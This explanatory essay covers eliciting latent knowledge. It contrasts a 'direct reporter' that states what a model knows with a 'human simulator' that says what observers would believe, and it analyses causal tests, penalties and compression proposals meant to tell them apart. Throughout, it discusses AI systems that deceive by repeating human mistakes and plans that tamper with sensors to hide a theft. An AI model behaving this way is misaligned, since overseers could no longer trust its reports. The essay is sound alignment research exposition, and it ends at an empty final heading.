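# Why shared internal features make a direct reporter and a human simulator hard to tell apart by causal tests

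## The two reporters and the model they read

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a machine learning system to report what it has worked out about the world, including facts that the people questioning it cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed it in this form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, at the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work on keeping powerful AI systems in line with human intentions. The knowledge is latent because it is in the system's internal computation and need not appear in its output. For example, a model that forecasts video has to track a lot that happens off camera, but it outputs only video. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

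A system trained to answer questions might learn that mapping, or it might learn to predict what its human questioners would believe, which scores equally well whenever the humans are right. In one family of proposals, researchers try to tell these outcomes apart by changing something inside the model and checking whether the answer changes.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues build the problem around an imaginary security system called the SmartVault. It is a building that holds a diamond, with a camera on the room and many sensors and actuators for stopping robberies. The owner can watch the camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them. The main part of this AI system is a predictor, a model that has learned to forecast camera footage from the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions. Humans judge which forecasts look good, another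 model learns to predict their judgements, and a search procedure picks a sequence of actions whose forecast scores well.

A person can follow some of these action sequences, but many are far too complicated. The person can judge those only by the predicted footage. Plans that keep the diamond on its pedestal, swap in a fake, or show the camera a false picture all produce footage of a diamond on a pedestal, so nothing makes the search favor the plans that keep the real diamond there. More cameras would make tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible. But they don't want to rely on this, because a sophisticated enough plan may defeat any set of sensors, and because an owner who keeps adding sensors to guard against their own security system is already in a bad position.

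Three variables describe the case. The world state, W, is whether the diamond is in the room, as the predictor represents it. The observation, O, is what the predictor expects the camera to show. Tampering, T, is an event that makes O stop reflecting W, such as a robber putting a screen in front of the lens.

The reason to think that the predictor represents W or T is its accuracy. Once the screen is up, the footage depends on the screen, so a model that forecasts this footage correctly after a complicated series of actions must take account of the screen somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering in such a case, though they admit that they have no formal definition of knowledge. Their informal criteria are partly causal. Under these criteria, some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with the fact, and the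 model achieves a lower loss (the error score that training reduces) because of this correlation.

The reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human language. Christiano and colleagues picture it as a second head on the predictor. The predictor first infers what is happening and then turns the result into video. The reporter shares the inference stage but turns the result into an answer. If the owner could ask "Is the diamond in the room?" and get an answer that tracked W, they could reject every plan that loses the diamond, even if they didn't understand how the tampering worked.

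### What each reporter computes

To pin down what a reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor is a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a network of variables, called nodes, with arrows from each node to the nodes that depend on it, and with probabilities attached. Some nodes might be high-level, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and others very low-level, such as the voltage on a particular wire. The predictor fixes the nodes for the footage so far and for the actions, infers a probability distribution over the rest, and outputs the part that concerns the later footage. The human also has a Bayes net, with different nodes. Christiano and colleagues accept that real models are much messier, but they argue that a training method meant to work in the worst case should work in a case this simple.

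A direct reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the "direct translator", translates the predictor's representation of the world into an answer. After the predictor finishes inference, the reporter applies functions that convert the predictor's nodes into the human's nodes. Suppose the predictor has a node for every position in space, recording what is there, while the human has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct reporter goes through the positions until it finds the diamond, checks which of the human's values covers that position, and sets the human's node to that value. It then answers from that node, without needing to work out how the scene would look to anyone.

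A human simulator answers with what a human would believe after seeing the predicted observations. The only information it uses from the predictor is the footage so far, the actions and the forecast footage. It then simulates how a person who saw this material would infer what is happening in the room.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a later document on proposed solutions, contrasts the reporters on a pair of worlds with identical footage, one with the diamond on its pedestal and one without. Adding an undisguised theft gives these answers to "Is the diamond in the room?":

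| What happens | Forecast footage | Direct reporter | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond stays | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it and fools the camera | Diamond on pedestal | No | Yes |

Researchers still use the distinction. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training language models under varying degrees of oversight and takes its framing from *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prefer "evaluation simulator" to "human simulator", since the grader in training need not be a person.

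### Why the training data fit both

Nobody can label the last row of the table by watching the footage, so the obvious approach is to train on easier cases. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a weak AI run the SmartVault. Humans can follow everything it does, and if it tampers with a sensor, it does so clumsily. On this data the humans are always right about the diamond, so the true answer and the human's answer are the same. A direct reporter gives that answer because it is true, and a human simulator gives it because a human would, so the two have identical loss. The labels therefore give gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss, no signal about which one to produce.

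Mistaken labels make matters worse. If a human wrongly records that the diamond is safe, the human simulator reproduces the mistake, and training penalizes the direct reporter for answering correctly. Christiano and colleagues set these errors aside, partly because they see plausible ways to remove them from the training set and partly because the problem seems hard enough without them.

A trusted human could produce better labels than a spectator by operating the vault, trying to fool the other humans, and then labelling the footage with inside knowledge of the trick. A reporter that imitates an ordinary spectator would get some of these questions wrong. A stronger imitator, which does the best inference it can within human understanding and checks the footage for every trick a human operator could have devised, would fit the new labels as well as a direct reporter does. But it would still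 miss an attack that exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows, and a superhuman planner might find such an attack.

The difficulty also arises without cameras. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to say whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels, which are always accurate. "Say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" are both optimal policies on the training data, but they give different answers when code has failures too subtle for the engineer to spot. Friedl and colleagues also prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even when the feedback is perfect.

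### Causal graphs and interventions

The two reporters differ in what their answers causally depend on. A causal graph represents this kind of dependence as a set of variables, with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. The variables with arrows into X are the parents of X, and an equation gives the value of X from its parents and an error term for whatever the graph leaves out. A variable is upstream of any variable computed from it, directly or through intermediate steps, and the computed variable is downstream of it.

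The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* has a stock example with three variables. Air pressure affects both the reading on a barometer and whether a storm comes, so it is upstream of both. The reading and the storm are reliably correlated, but no causal arrow connects them, so neither is upstream of the other.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and recomputes what depends on it. In the graph, it removes every arrow into that variable. It replaces the equation for X with "X = x" and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting a variable is therefore different from observing it. Suppose that pressure is low on half of all days, and that a low barometer reading and a storm occur on exactly those days. Someone who sees a low reading can be certain of a storm, but someone who pushes the needle down by hand learns nothing about the weather, so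 the chance of a storm is still one half. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks the difference with a "do" operator. P(storm | reading = low) is 1, while P(storm | do(reading = low)) is 1/2.

Interventions look promising for the reporter problem because two systems can match on every observation and still respond differently to an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with a pair of linear systems. With simple coefficients, both contain the equation Y = X + U, where U is noise. In the first system, Z = X + Y + V, where V is also noise, so Y is a cause of Z. In the second, Z = 2X + (U + V), which comes from substituting the equation for Y into the first system's equation for Z, and Y has no effect on Z. When X is 1 and there is no noise, both systems give Y = 1 and Z = 2, and they also match for any other values of X and the noise. If we set Y to 5 and leave X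 and the noise unchanged, Z becomes 6 in the first system and remains 2 in the second.

Neural networks are unusually good subjects for this sort of experiment. A Stanford AI Lab blog post describes them as closed, deterministic systems in which the causal relations between all the components can be inspected. An experimenter can set any internal value and rerun the rest of the network. The hard part is finding the internal values that correspond to a variable of interest, such as W.

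### Interchange interventions

A network's internal state at some location is a long list of numbers, and nobody can write down by hand the list that stands for "the diamond is gone". An interchange intervention avoids this problem by replacing part of the model's internal state on one input with the same part from another input, then running the rest of the computation.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores the partial sum at some location, and then adds the third. On the input (1, 2, 3) it outputs 6. On (4, 5, 6) the partial sum should be 9. The experimenter copies the state at the chosen location from the (4, 5, 6) run into the (1, 2, 3) run. If the hypothesis is right, the network now outputs 9 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would mean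 that the swap made no difference, and 15 would suggest that the location already held the full sum. The hypothesis has to predict the output correctly for every pair of inputs, so a single 12 supports it but does not establish it.

Interventions can provide evidence that a network uses the information in its internal state, which reading the state does not. Researchers often read the state with a probe, a small model trained to recover some quantity from it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Geiger and colleagues construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by design, plays no causal role. Similarly, a reporter's input could contain W in an easily readable form while its answer depends only on O. Accurate answers don't establish the mechanism either, since, as the Stanford AI Lab notes, a model can have perfect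 accuracy on ordinary inputs and still fail to match the hypothesised mechanism under interchange interventions.

In work on language models, this operation is usually called activation patching. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, use the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". They rerun the Colosseum prompt but replace the internal state at one layer and one word position with the state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the completion changes to "Paris", that state was enough to produce the change in this context. If it stays "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere.

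The analogous experiment on the SmartVault would start from two runs with the same forecast footage. In one, the diamond stays, and in the other, a robber takes it and fools the camera. Suppose an experimenter has found the part of the predictor's state that carries W, copies it from the theft run into the uneventful run, and asks whether the diamond is in the room. A direct reporter should switch from yes to no. If a human simulator kept answering yes, the experiment could distinguish the two reporters, which their answers on checkable cases cannot do. But the simulator might switch too, because the forecast footage depends on W and the simulated human's belief depends on the footage.

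## How one set of features comes to drive both answers

A human simulator depends on W even if its only input is the forecast footage, because the predictor has to compute what happens in the vault before it can forecast what the camera will show.

In an undisguised theft, for example, the predictor forecasts footage of an empty pedestal, and the human simulator answers no when asked whether the diamond is still there. If an experimenter changes the predictor's state to represent the diamond staying in place, the forecast footage shows the diamond and the simulator's answer changes to yes. A direct reporter gives the same two answers without using the forecast footage.

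### Where the computation splits

Paul Christiano described this overlap in 2021, before *Eliciting latent knowledge* came out. He imagined a model that receives video of the last few days and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. He called the direct reporter the "intended" model and the human simulator the "instrumental" model. He said the two share almost all their computation, because most of it goes into figuring out what actually happens. They differ only at the end, when a "head" on top of the world model extracts an answer. If the world model predicts that someone will blackmail Alice, the intended head uses this prediction to report the blackmail, and the instrumental head uses it to work out whether the people labelling the data would notice.

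In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Evan Hubinger wrote the honest model and the mimicking model as three-line programs. Both programs share their first two lines, which turn the input into a set of axioms about the world and then deduce further statements from those axioms. In the last line, the honest program translates the question into the model's internal language, finds the statement that answers it, and translates the result back. The mimicking program instead searches the deduced statements for one about how a human would answer the question, and outputs that answer. It can treat the question as a string of characters, without interpreting it.

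The statement about the human's reply is deduced from the axioms, just like the statement about the diamond. Changing an axiom can therefore change both statements.

Christiano also considered a case where the AI and the human describe the world in different terms, and here the shared dependence shows up in the mathematics. Let s′ be a state of the world in the AI's terms and s a state in the human's terms. Let obs′(s′) and obs(s) be the observations that these states produce. The two ways of translating s′ are:

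- Direct reporter: c(s′), where c is a map from the AI's states to the human's. For example, c might group many small parts into one object.
- Human simulator: P(s | obs(s) = obs′(s′)), the probabilities that the human would assign to each state s after seeing what s′ produces.

The direct reporter's and the human simulator's answers are both functions of the state s′. The simulator's answer depends on s′ only through the observations obs′, so it can't distinguish states that produce the same observations, such as a safe diamond and a disguised theft. But when a change in s′ alters the observations, the simulator's answer can change too.

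The simulated human might be part of the predictor or part of the reporter. A predictor that forecasts human behaviour already contains a model of people, and Christiano and colleagues think that a reporter trained jointly with it would almost inevitably reuse this model. They concentrate on a reporter that models the human on its own, because this requires fewer assumptions and because a method that only prevented reuse would not rule it out. For the shared dependence, the location makes little difference. In either case the simulated person forms a belief from the footage, and the footage depends on W. (A simulator might also copy W directly in some cases, which makes the tests harder still.)

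### Letting one head constrain the other

The overlap also gives a reason to expect human simulators, which Christiano illustrated with made-up numbers. Suppose the world model takes N bits to specify, where N is a trillion, and the honest head takes another 10,000 because it needs rules for translating the world model into language. The head that predicts human answers might take only 1,000, since the world model already contains people who use language and the head only has to point to their answers. A training process that favours simple models would then produce the human simulator, at N + 1,000 bits, rather than the direct reporter, at N + 10,000.

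His proposal was to make the honest head pay for its extra bits by constraining the model of the human. The training process would behave as if it filled in the parameters in two stages:

1. It specifies both heads and half of the world model, leaving out everything about how humans answer questions. This costs N/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. It specifies the rest, but accepts only versions in which the two heads agree on a set of questions with correct human answers.

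Very few possible models of a human use language correctly, so the agreement condition provides much of the information needed to specify the human. If a random model of a human has a 2^(−10,000) chance of satisfying the condition, then specifying the human takes 10,000 fewer bits. The second stage takes N/2 − 10,000 bits, and the total is N + 1,000, the same as for the human simulator alone.

At best, this would remove the human simulator's advantage. To favour honest answers, Christiano wanted to add questions on which a simple labelling process makes mistakes that a more careful one corrects. He acknowledged that this needed strong assumptions, and that training could make the heads agree unhelpfully, by turning one into a copy of the other.

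Hubinger's post lists many further problems. For example, one variant checks for agreement on all possible inputs, not just the training data, but exempts inputs the human couldn't understand. Training could satisfy this condition by choosing a model of a human who understands nothing, which exempts every input. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and considers it close to fatal for that variant.

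The proposal is relevant to causal tests because it deliberately builds both kinds of reporter as heads on one world model. The heads depend on the same upstream features and agree wherever people can check the answers, but neither fact shows which head is honest.

### A worked example with three variables

The smallest example of the problem uses W, T and O as binary variables:

- W = 1 if the diamond is in the room, and 0 if it isn't.
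- T = 1 if someone has tampered with the camera so that it shows a diamond whatever is in the room, and 0 otherwise.
- O = 1 if the predicted footage shows a diamond, and 0 if it shows an empty pedestal.

The footage shows a diamond if there is one (W = 1) or if tampering fakes one (T = 1), so O = max(W, T). The direct reporter answers W, and the human simulator answers O because the simulated human believes the footage. T covers only tampering that a viewer wouldn't notice, since a viewer who noticed it would stop trusting the footage.

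In the causal graph, arrows run from W and T to O, and from O to the human simulator's answer. Another arrow runs directly from W to the direct reporter's answer. W is therefore upstream of both answers, while T is upstream only of the human simulator's.

| W | T | O | Direct reporter | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
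| 0 | 1 | 1 | No | Yes |

The answers differ only when the diamond is gone but the faked footage still shows it. Suppose an experimenter switches W and recomputes everything downstream. With T = 0, both answers flip, because the footage changes along with the diamond. With T = 1, only the direct reporter's answer flips, because the footage shows a diamond either way.

This explains how an interchange intervention between an uneventful run (W = 1, T = 0) and a disguised theft (W = 0, T = 1) can fail to separate the reporters. Copying only W from the theft run into the uneventful run gives W = 0 and T = 0, which is a theft without tampering. The recomputed footage shows an empty pedestal, and both reporters switch to no. Copying only W from the uneventful run into the theft run gives W = 1 and T = 1. The footage doesn't change, so the human simulator still answers yes, but the direct reporter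 switches from no to yes. The same pair of runs can therefore separate the reporters or fail to, depending on which run receives the copied value. An experimenter could also hold O fixed while changing W.

### What an average over test cases hides

Experimenters often summarize many interventions by their average effect. Here, that is the average answer after setting W to 1 minus the average answer after setting W to 0, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Suppose 1% of the test cases involve tampering.

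The direct reporter always answers 1 after do(W = 1) and 0 after do(W = 0), so the effect of W on its answer is 1.00.

The human simulator's answer is always 1 after do(W = 1), because the footage then shows a diamond. After do(W = 0), its answer is 1 only when T = 1, which is 1% of the time. The effect of W on the answer is therefore 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

In general, the effect on the human simulator's answer is 1 − P(T = 1). If the test set contains only cases that people can check, T = 0 in every case, so the effects on the two reporters' answers are exactly equal, and adding more such cases won't distinguish the reporters.

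Even with 1% tampering, the difference is easy to miss. A random sample of 100 cases has about a 37% chance of containing no tampering, and it takes 299 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one tampered case. Real interventions also sometimes fail. If the edit to W fails in 2% of cases for unrelated reasons, and the answer then stays the same, the measured effects drop to 0.98 and about 0.97. An experimenter who found 0.97 could reasonably attribute the shortfall to failed edits.

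The human simulator can be far from good enough even when the rate of tampering is only 1%. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a robber intends to steal the diamond, and the SmartVault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing looks wrong. The diamond appears safe in about 2% of cases. If the two events are independent, it is actually gone in about half of these. The owner only considers plans where the diamond appears safe, so the human simulator would be wrong about half of the time. Among these plans, the average effect of W on its answer is about 0.50, compared with 1.00 for the direct reporter. Searching for good-looking footage could make the simulator wrong even more often if tampering is easier than stopping the robber.

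So the average effect depends heavily on which cases it includes. It can be 0.99 over all cases and 0.50 over the cases a planner would select.

### Dependence is necessary but not enough

A direct reporter answers with W, so its answer depends on W. If an experimenter changes W and the answer never changes, the reporter isn't direct. (This assumes the edit changed the predictor's whole representation of W. If the predictor stores W in two places and the experimenter changes only one, a direct reporter might read the other.) But an answer that depends on W doesn't prove that the reporter is direct. In the worked example, the human simulator's answer also changes with W, in the right direction and nearly all the time.

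General sensitivity to the predictor's state is even weaker evidence. Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's prize contest proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes, since a human simulator gives the same answer for any two worlds with the same footage. The Center's counterexample was a reporter that works out which worlds a human would consider possible given the footage, then picks one using the predictor's state as a random seed. Its answers vary with the state, as the reward requires, but they don't track what happened to the diamond.

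The same caution applies to results on language models. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites Marks and Tegmark, who showed that large language models represent truth along an approximately linear direction in their internal state, and Li and colleagues, who showed that intervening along this direction can make models more truthful. These findings are good evidence that the representation affects the output. We would expect them if the model reports what it represents as true, but also if it predicts what a well-informed person would say and that prediction depends on the same direction.

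Finding a feature that tracks the truth doesn't settle the matter either, since a predictor with a human simulator attached has one too.

### When the predictor counts as knowing

Christiano and colleagues list seven informal criteria for saying that a model knows its answer is worse than an alternative. They don't claim that a model must meet all seven to know this, but if it meets them all and still gives the worse answer, they count that as a clear failure of the training method.

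If a robber takes the diamond and puts up a screen showing a picture of it, the human simulator answers no to the question "Has someone tampered with the camera?", though the better answer is yes.

| Criterion | How the SmartVault case meets it |
| --- | --- |
| The question is unambiguously about something in the world | There is a screen in front of the lens |
| The two answers are very different | Yes and no |
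| The fact has observable effects that humans roughly understand | People know that a screen can block or replace a view |
| The AI understands how humans talk about the fact, and answers correctly when they can judge it | Both reporters report clumsy tampering |
| The best output depends on the fact | Without the screen, the right forecast is an empty pedestal |
| Some feature correlates robustly with the fact, and this correlation causes a lower loss | T correlates with tampering and improves the forecast |
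| On this input, the same feature makes the output score much better than it would if the worse answer were right | A forecast of a diamond would score badly if there were no screen |

The predictor meets these criteria with either reporter attached. Most of the criteria concern the question, the world, or the forecast, and replacing one reporter with the other doesn't change the predictor's features, forecasts or forecasting loss. The one criterion that mentions the model's answers requires them to be correct only where humans can judge, and both reporters meet it. The criteria should hold with either reporter, because they are meant to identify cases where a model knows the truth and says something else, and a human simulator is the main example.

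Counting the loss on question answering as well as forecasting doesn't help tell the two reporters apart. On the training questions, the direct reporter depends on W because W is the answer it gives, and the human simulator depends on W because the predictor can't get the footage right without it. Removing W from the predictor would make both reporters get training questions wrong. The correlation between W and the diamond is therefore causally responsible for low loss in both cases.

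It is less clear whether the predictor represents the diamond itself. When T = 1, the footage is the same whether or not the diamond is there, so the forecast scores equally well either way and W doesn't meet the last criterion. A predictor trained only on footage might not need to represent the diamond once a perfect screen is up. The argument from accurate forecasts shows only that the predictor must represent the *tampering*. Sometimes representing the tampering involves representing the diamond, as when the robber swaps it for a fake. In other cases, whether the predictor represents the diamond's absence depends on whether the theft affects anything else it has to forecast.

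Some recent work turns the causal part of these criteria into a score. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, take a direction in a language model's internal state, push the state slightly forwards and backwards along it, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer changes. If v is the direction and ε is the size of the push, the score is

[P(correct answer after adding εv) − P(correct answer after subtracting εv)] / 2ε.

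If the score exceeds a threshold, they classify the feature as genuine knowledge.

Suppose we apply this to a graded version of the SmartVault, where the predictor's confidence in W can vary slightly. In an ordinary case, with the diamond in the room and no tampering, raising W makes the direct reporter more likely to say yes. It also makes the footage more likely to show a diamond, so the human simulator is more likely to say yes too. W can pass the test with either reporter. A feature that represents only what the viewer would believe can also pass with a human simulator, because raising it raises the probability of the correct answer. Christiano and colleagues raise a similar concern about interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. A researcher looking for a neuron that represents the diamond might instead find one that represents a human *thinking* there is a diamond.

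The score does separate the reporters on a disguised theft, where the correct answer is no. Pushing W down makes the direct reporter more likely to answer no, while the human simulator keeps answering yes. But the experimenter has to know the correct answer to compute the score, and in these cases people watching the footage would get it wrong.

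## Telling the reporters apart by which features they read

Both reporters' answers depend on W, but the human simulator's depends on it through the forecast footage, which the predictor computes last. A training method could therefore check which of the predictor's features a reporter reads, rather than whether W affects its answer, and favour reporters that read earlier features. This wouldn't require anyone to know the correct answer in a disguised theft.

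### The downstream penalty

Christiano and colleagues describe this strategy as penalizing dependence on "downstream" variables. The footage is the most downstream variable, and the predictor represents the diamond before it predicts the footage, so a reporter that depends on the footage is suspect.

The training method lets the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations (its internal values) to read, and adds a penalty to the loss:

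loss = answer loss + λ × (cost of computing the activations it reads + cost of the reporter's own computation)

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. Both reporters have the same answer loss on the training questions, so their total losses differ only in the penalty. Because the penalty applies to each question separately, training favors the reporter with the lower average penalty.

The penalty needs to count both the computation that produces the activations a reporter reads and the reporter's own computation. If it counted only the reporter's own computation, the human simulator could read the finished footage without penalty and then reason as a human would, which takes about the same amount of work however large the predictor is. Direct reporting might require looking at more and more variables as the predictor grows, so it could end up with the larger penalty. If the penalty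 counted only the computation that produces the activations, a reporter could read the predictor's inputs and random choices, which come first and take almost no computation to produce, and then redo all of the predictor's work itself.

For a neural network, this is similar to attaching a question-answering head at every layer and preferring heads that branch off early.

The appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives pseudocode that combines the two costs. It assumes that the predictor produces its variables one at a time, each from the earlier variables and a fresh random number. Someone with all the random numbers can rebuild any variable, but has to rebuild the variables it depends on first. The method therefore gives the reporter the random numbers instead of the finished variables, and charges it for running time. Slightly simplified, the procedure for one training example is:

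```
earlier, actions, later = draw_example()
question = human.ask(earlier, actions, later)
noise = random_numbers_behind(earlier, actions, later)

start_clock()
answer = reporter(question, noise, earlier, actions)
time = stop_clock()

loss = human.grade(question, answer) + 0.1 * time
```

Here `earlier` and `later` are the two parts of the video. The reporter doesn't receive `later`, so a human simulator that wants to see the later footage has to rebuild it, along with everything it depends on. (In practice, the developers would work out the running time from the reporter's architecture rather than use a clock, because gradient descent needs a penalty it can differentiate.)

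### When the direct reporter can stop first

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the hoped-for result with a robber who puts up a fake screen, takes the diamond and leaves. Much later, the screen rips, and the viewer realises that something is wrong. Suppose the predictor simulates these events in order, with the theft in the third minute of ten and the rip in the ninth. A direct reporter can answer "no" after three simulated minutes. The human simulator has to wait for the rip, because until then it can't tell whether the viewer will find out.

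The three-variable example shows the same advantage in numbers. If the predictor computes W, then T, then O, and each takes one unit of computation, the direct reporter can read W after one unit, while a human simulator that waits for O needs three. These counts leave out the reporter's own computation.

However, a human simulator doesn't have to read O. If W = 1, the footage will show a diamond whatever the value of T, so the simulator can answer yes without reading T. If W = 0, it also has to read T, which brings the cost to 2. Its average cost is 1 + P(W = 0), where P(W = 0) is the share of training cases with no diamond in the room. This version gives the same answers as the one that reads O, at a lower cost. It still costs more than the direct reporter, so the penalty favors the direct reporter here, as intended.

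### The robber who tampers first

The penalty fails when the predictor can tell what the human will believe before it can tell what is true. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which this happens:

1. A robber tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place. The robber is very competent, and no human will get any clue about the tampering.
2. The robber checks whether the theft would go undetected, and will go ahead only if it would.
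3. The robber takes the diamond.

After step 1, it is still unclear whether the diamond will be stolen, but it is already clear that no human will believe it was. A reporter that notices this can immediately say that the diamond is in the room. This answer is wrong, but the reporter can give it after reading only early features, as the penalty encourages.

Training could produce such a reporter because each extra variable it reads in a very large predictor takes a lot of computation. The reporter therefore does best to start at the beginning and stop once reading more isn't worth the computation. It can also benefit from searching for arguments that settle the answer early, for example by running a faster and less accurate simulation. Even if these arguments rarely work, they save a lot of computation when they do.

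A direct reporter would say yes only after finding an argument that the diamond will be in the room. The bad reporter also says yes if it finds an argument that the human will *believe* the diamond is in the room, so it sometimes finishes sooner. If this ever saves computation on the training set without producing wrong answers there, the penalty favours the bad reporter.

This doesn't require any tampering in the training data. Suppose the diamond is in the room at one moment, and by the next moment either it is still there or something confusing has left the human unsure. The training set includes only questions the human can answer confidently, so it leaves out the confusing cases. A reporter that reads the diamond's location at the first moment can answer yes about the second without further computation and match every training label. It has learned to say yes when the human won't be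 confident that the diamond is missing. After deployment, this rule gives the wrong answer about the robber who tampers first.

In the three-variable example, the robber's plan changes the order of computation to T, then W, then O, because whether the theft happens now depends on whether the tampering worked. The direct reporter needs W, so it can answer only after two variables have been computed. The human simulator reads T first. If T = 1, it answers yes after just one variable. If T = 0, the footage will match the room, so it also reads W and answers after two.

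| Order of computation | Average cost of direct reporter | Average cost of human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W, T, O | 1 | 1 + P(W = 0) |
| T, W, O | 2 | 2 − P(T = 1) |

If the training set has no cases with T = 1, the penalties in the second row are equal and give no reason to prefer either reporter. If it has some where the robber tampers with the camera but doesn't get the diamond, the labels are still correct, and the human simulator has the lower penalty. The difference may be tiny, but nothing outweighs it because the reporters' answers are equally good on this data.

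The tampering could also come from the SmartVault's own actions rather than a robber's. If early, thorough tampering is the only kind that makes the bad reporter output that the diamond is safe, a search for plans that get this answer will tend to find plans that tamper in this way.

The penalty is still partly useful, because the bad reporter can't always find a shortcut. When it can't, it may have to work out where the diamond is, as a direct reporter would. Christiano and colleagues therefore hope that a better version of the penalty would force bad reporters to contain a direct reporter, along with some shortcuts. If we knew the shortcuts, we could search for a direct reporter that scores well when combined with them, and then remove the shortcuts. In general we won't know them, so Christiano and colleagues suggest having humans with AI assistance play the same penalized question-answering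 game, using learned information that includes the direct reporter and the shortcuts. The humans could then ignore the shortcuts when they wanted true answers. Christiano and colleagues think it is plausible, but less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for typical bad reporters to have this structure.

### Limiting what the reporter can read

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for its prize contest in early 2022. Several tried to exploit the same difference between the reporters without measuring how far downstream each reporter reads. Bryan Chen, Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Hilton, Kevin Wang, Maria Shakhova and Thane Ruthenis won prizes for such proposals. Many of these combined several of the ideas below.

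One idea is to penalize a reporter according to how many activations it reads, whether they come early or late. However, a few activations are sometimes enough to work out what the human will believe but not what is true. Suppose the predictor records what is at each position in the vault. A direct reporter might have to check many positions to establish that the diamond is gone. But a human simulator might need only one activation, which shows that the camera is playing a recording, to predict that the viewer will think the diamond is safe.

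Another proposal trains a reconstructor, a second model, to predict parts of the footage from the activations the reporter has read. The reporter is penalized if the reconstructor succeeds. The proposal assumes that a human simulator needs information about what the footage will show, while a direct reporter doesn't. But predicting the human's belief doesn't require information about all of the footage. It may be enough to predict that nothing suspicious will appear on camera, which leaves most of the footage undetermined. In the Center's counterexample, as before, reading the activations that reveal the human's belief sometimes carries a lower penalty than reading the ones that reveal the truth.

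The reconstructor can also penalize a direct reporter, because W is informative about the footage. In the three-variable example with 1% tampering, a reconstructor given only W can predict O = W and be right at least 99% of the time.

In both proposals, the reporter chooses what to read as it goes. We could instead allow it to read only a small, fixed set of activations for each question. This might work if the predictor simulated the vault cell by cell, since the same activations would always represent the cells around the pedestal. But the predictor might keep a list of claims about the world in some internal language. The claim about the diamond could be the twelfth entry on one input and the four-hundredth on another, depending on which other claims were added first. A direct reporter restricted to a fixed set of entries would often miss that claim. Letting the reporter search the list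 would solve this, but the reporter could then once again choose what to read, and the earlier counterexample would apply.

We could also train many reporters and give each a random subset of the predictor's activations. Some subsets might contain enough information for direct reporting but not for simulating the human, and those would force the reporter to be direct. The Center objects that if simulating the human takes far fewer activations, nearly every subset that allows direct reporting will allow simulation too.

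For example, suppose direct reporting needs 1,000 particular activations and human simulation needs 10 others, and a subset includes each activation with probability 0.999. Then:

- About 37% of subsets allow direct reporting (0.999^1000).
- About 99% of these also allow human simulation (0.999^10).
- Only about 0.4% of all subsets allow direct reporting alone.

With 50 reporters, there is about an 83% chance that none of them has a subset of this last kind. Leaving out more activations doesn't help, because subsets that allow direct reporting then quickly become very rare. A few thousand reporters would probably include some that had to be direct, and the Center thinks that having even one direct reporter in the collection would provide most of the benefit. The method might therefore work with these numbers, but it gets much worse if simulation needs only one or two activations, or if the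 predictor stores the relevant information in several places. The Center also considers cleverer ways to choose which activations to leave out, which might do better but face the same kind of counterexample.

### Compressing the predictor's state

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer won a prize for a different approach, as did an entrant called "P". They proposed training a compressor, a model that rewrites the predictor's state as a shorter state Z before the reporter sees it. Z has to contain enough information to answer a large set of questions, but not enough to reconstruct the footage. Training could make Z as small as possible, or penalize the compressor when another model can predict the footage from Z. They hoped the reporter would then lack the details it needs to work out what a human would believe, so answering honestly would be its best option.

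However, the compressor still has access to the whole state, and it could simulate the human itself. It would compute what a human would believe about the possible worlds after watching the footage, discard every difference between worlds that doesn't affect the answers to the questions, and encode the result as efficiently as possible. Z would then contain the human's mistakes, and even a reporter that read it faithfully would repeat them.

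This kind of compression is very efficient because the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions fit into 20 bits, while a description of the vault in the predictor's own terms could take billions. A compressor that translates the state directly and stores the true answers also needs only 20 bits, so making Z small doesn't favor true answers over the answers a human would give.

Even so, compression seems to make cheating harder than the other proposals do. The compressor's most straightforward way to cheat is to list every possible world and calculate how likely a human would think each one is, which is far too much work. Some tricks can approximate the result with little computation in some settings, but the Center treats their availability as a further pessimistic assumption. In practice, the Center expects the best compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate the human in others.

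### Whether the truth comes first in language models

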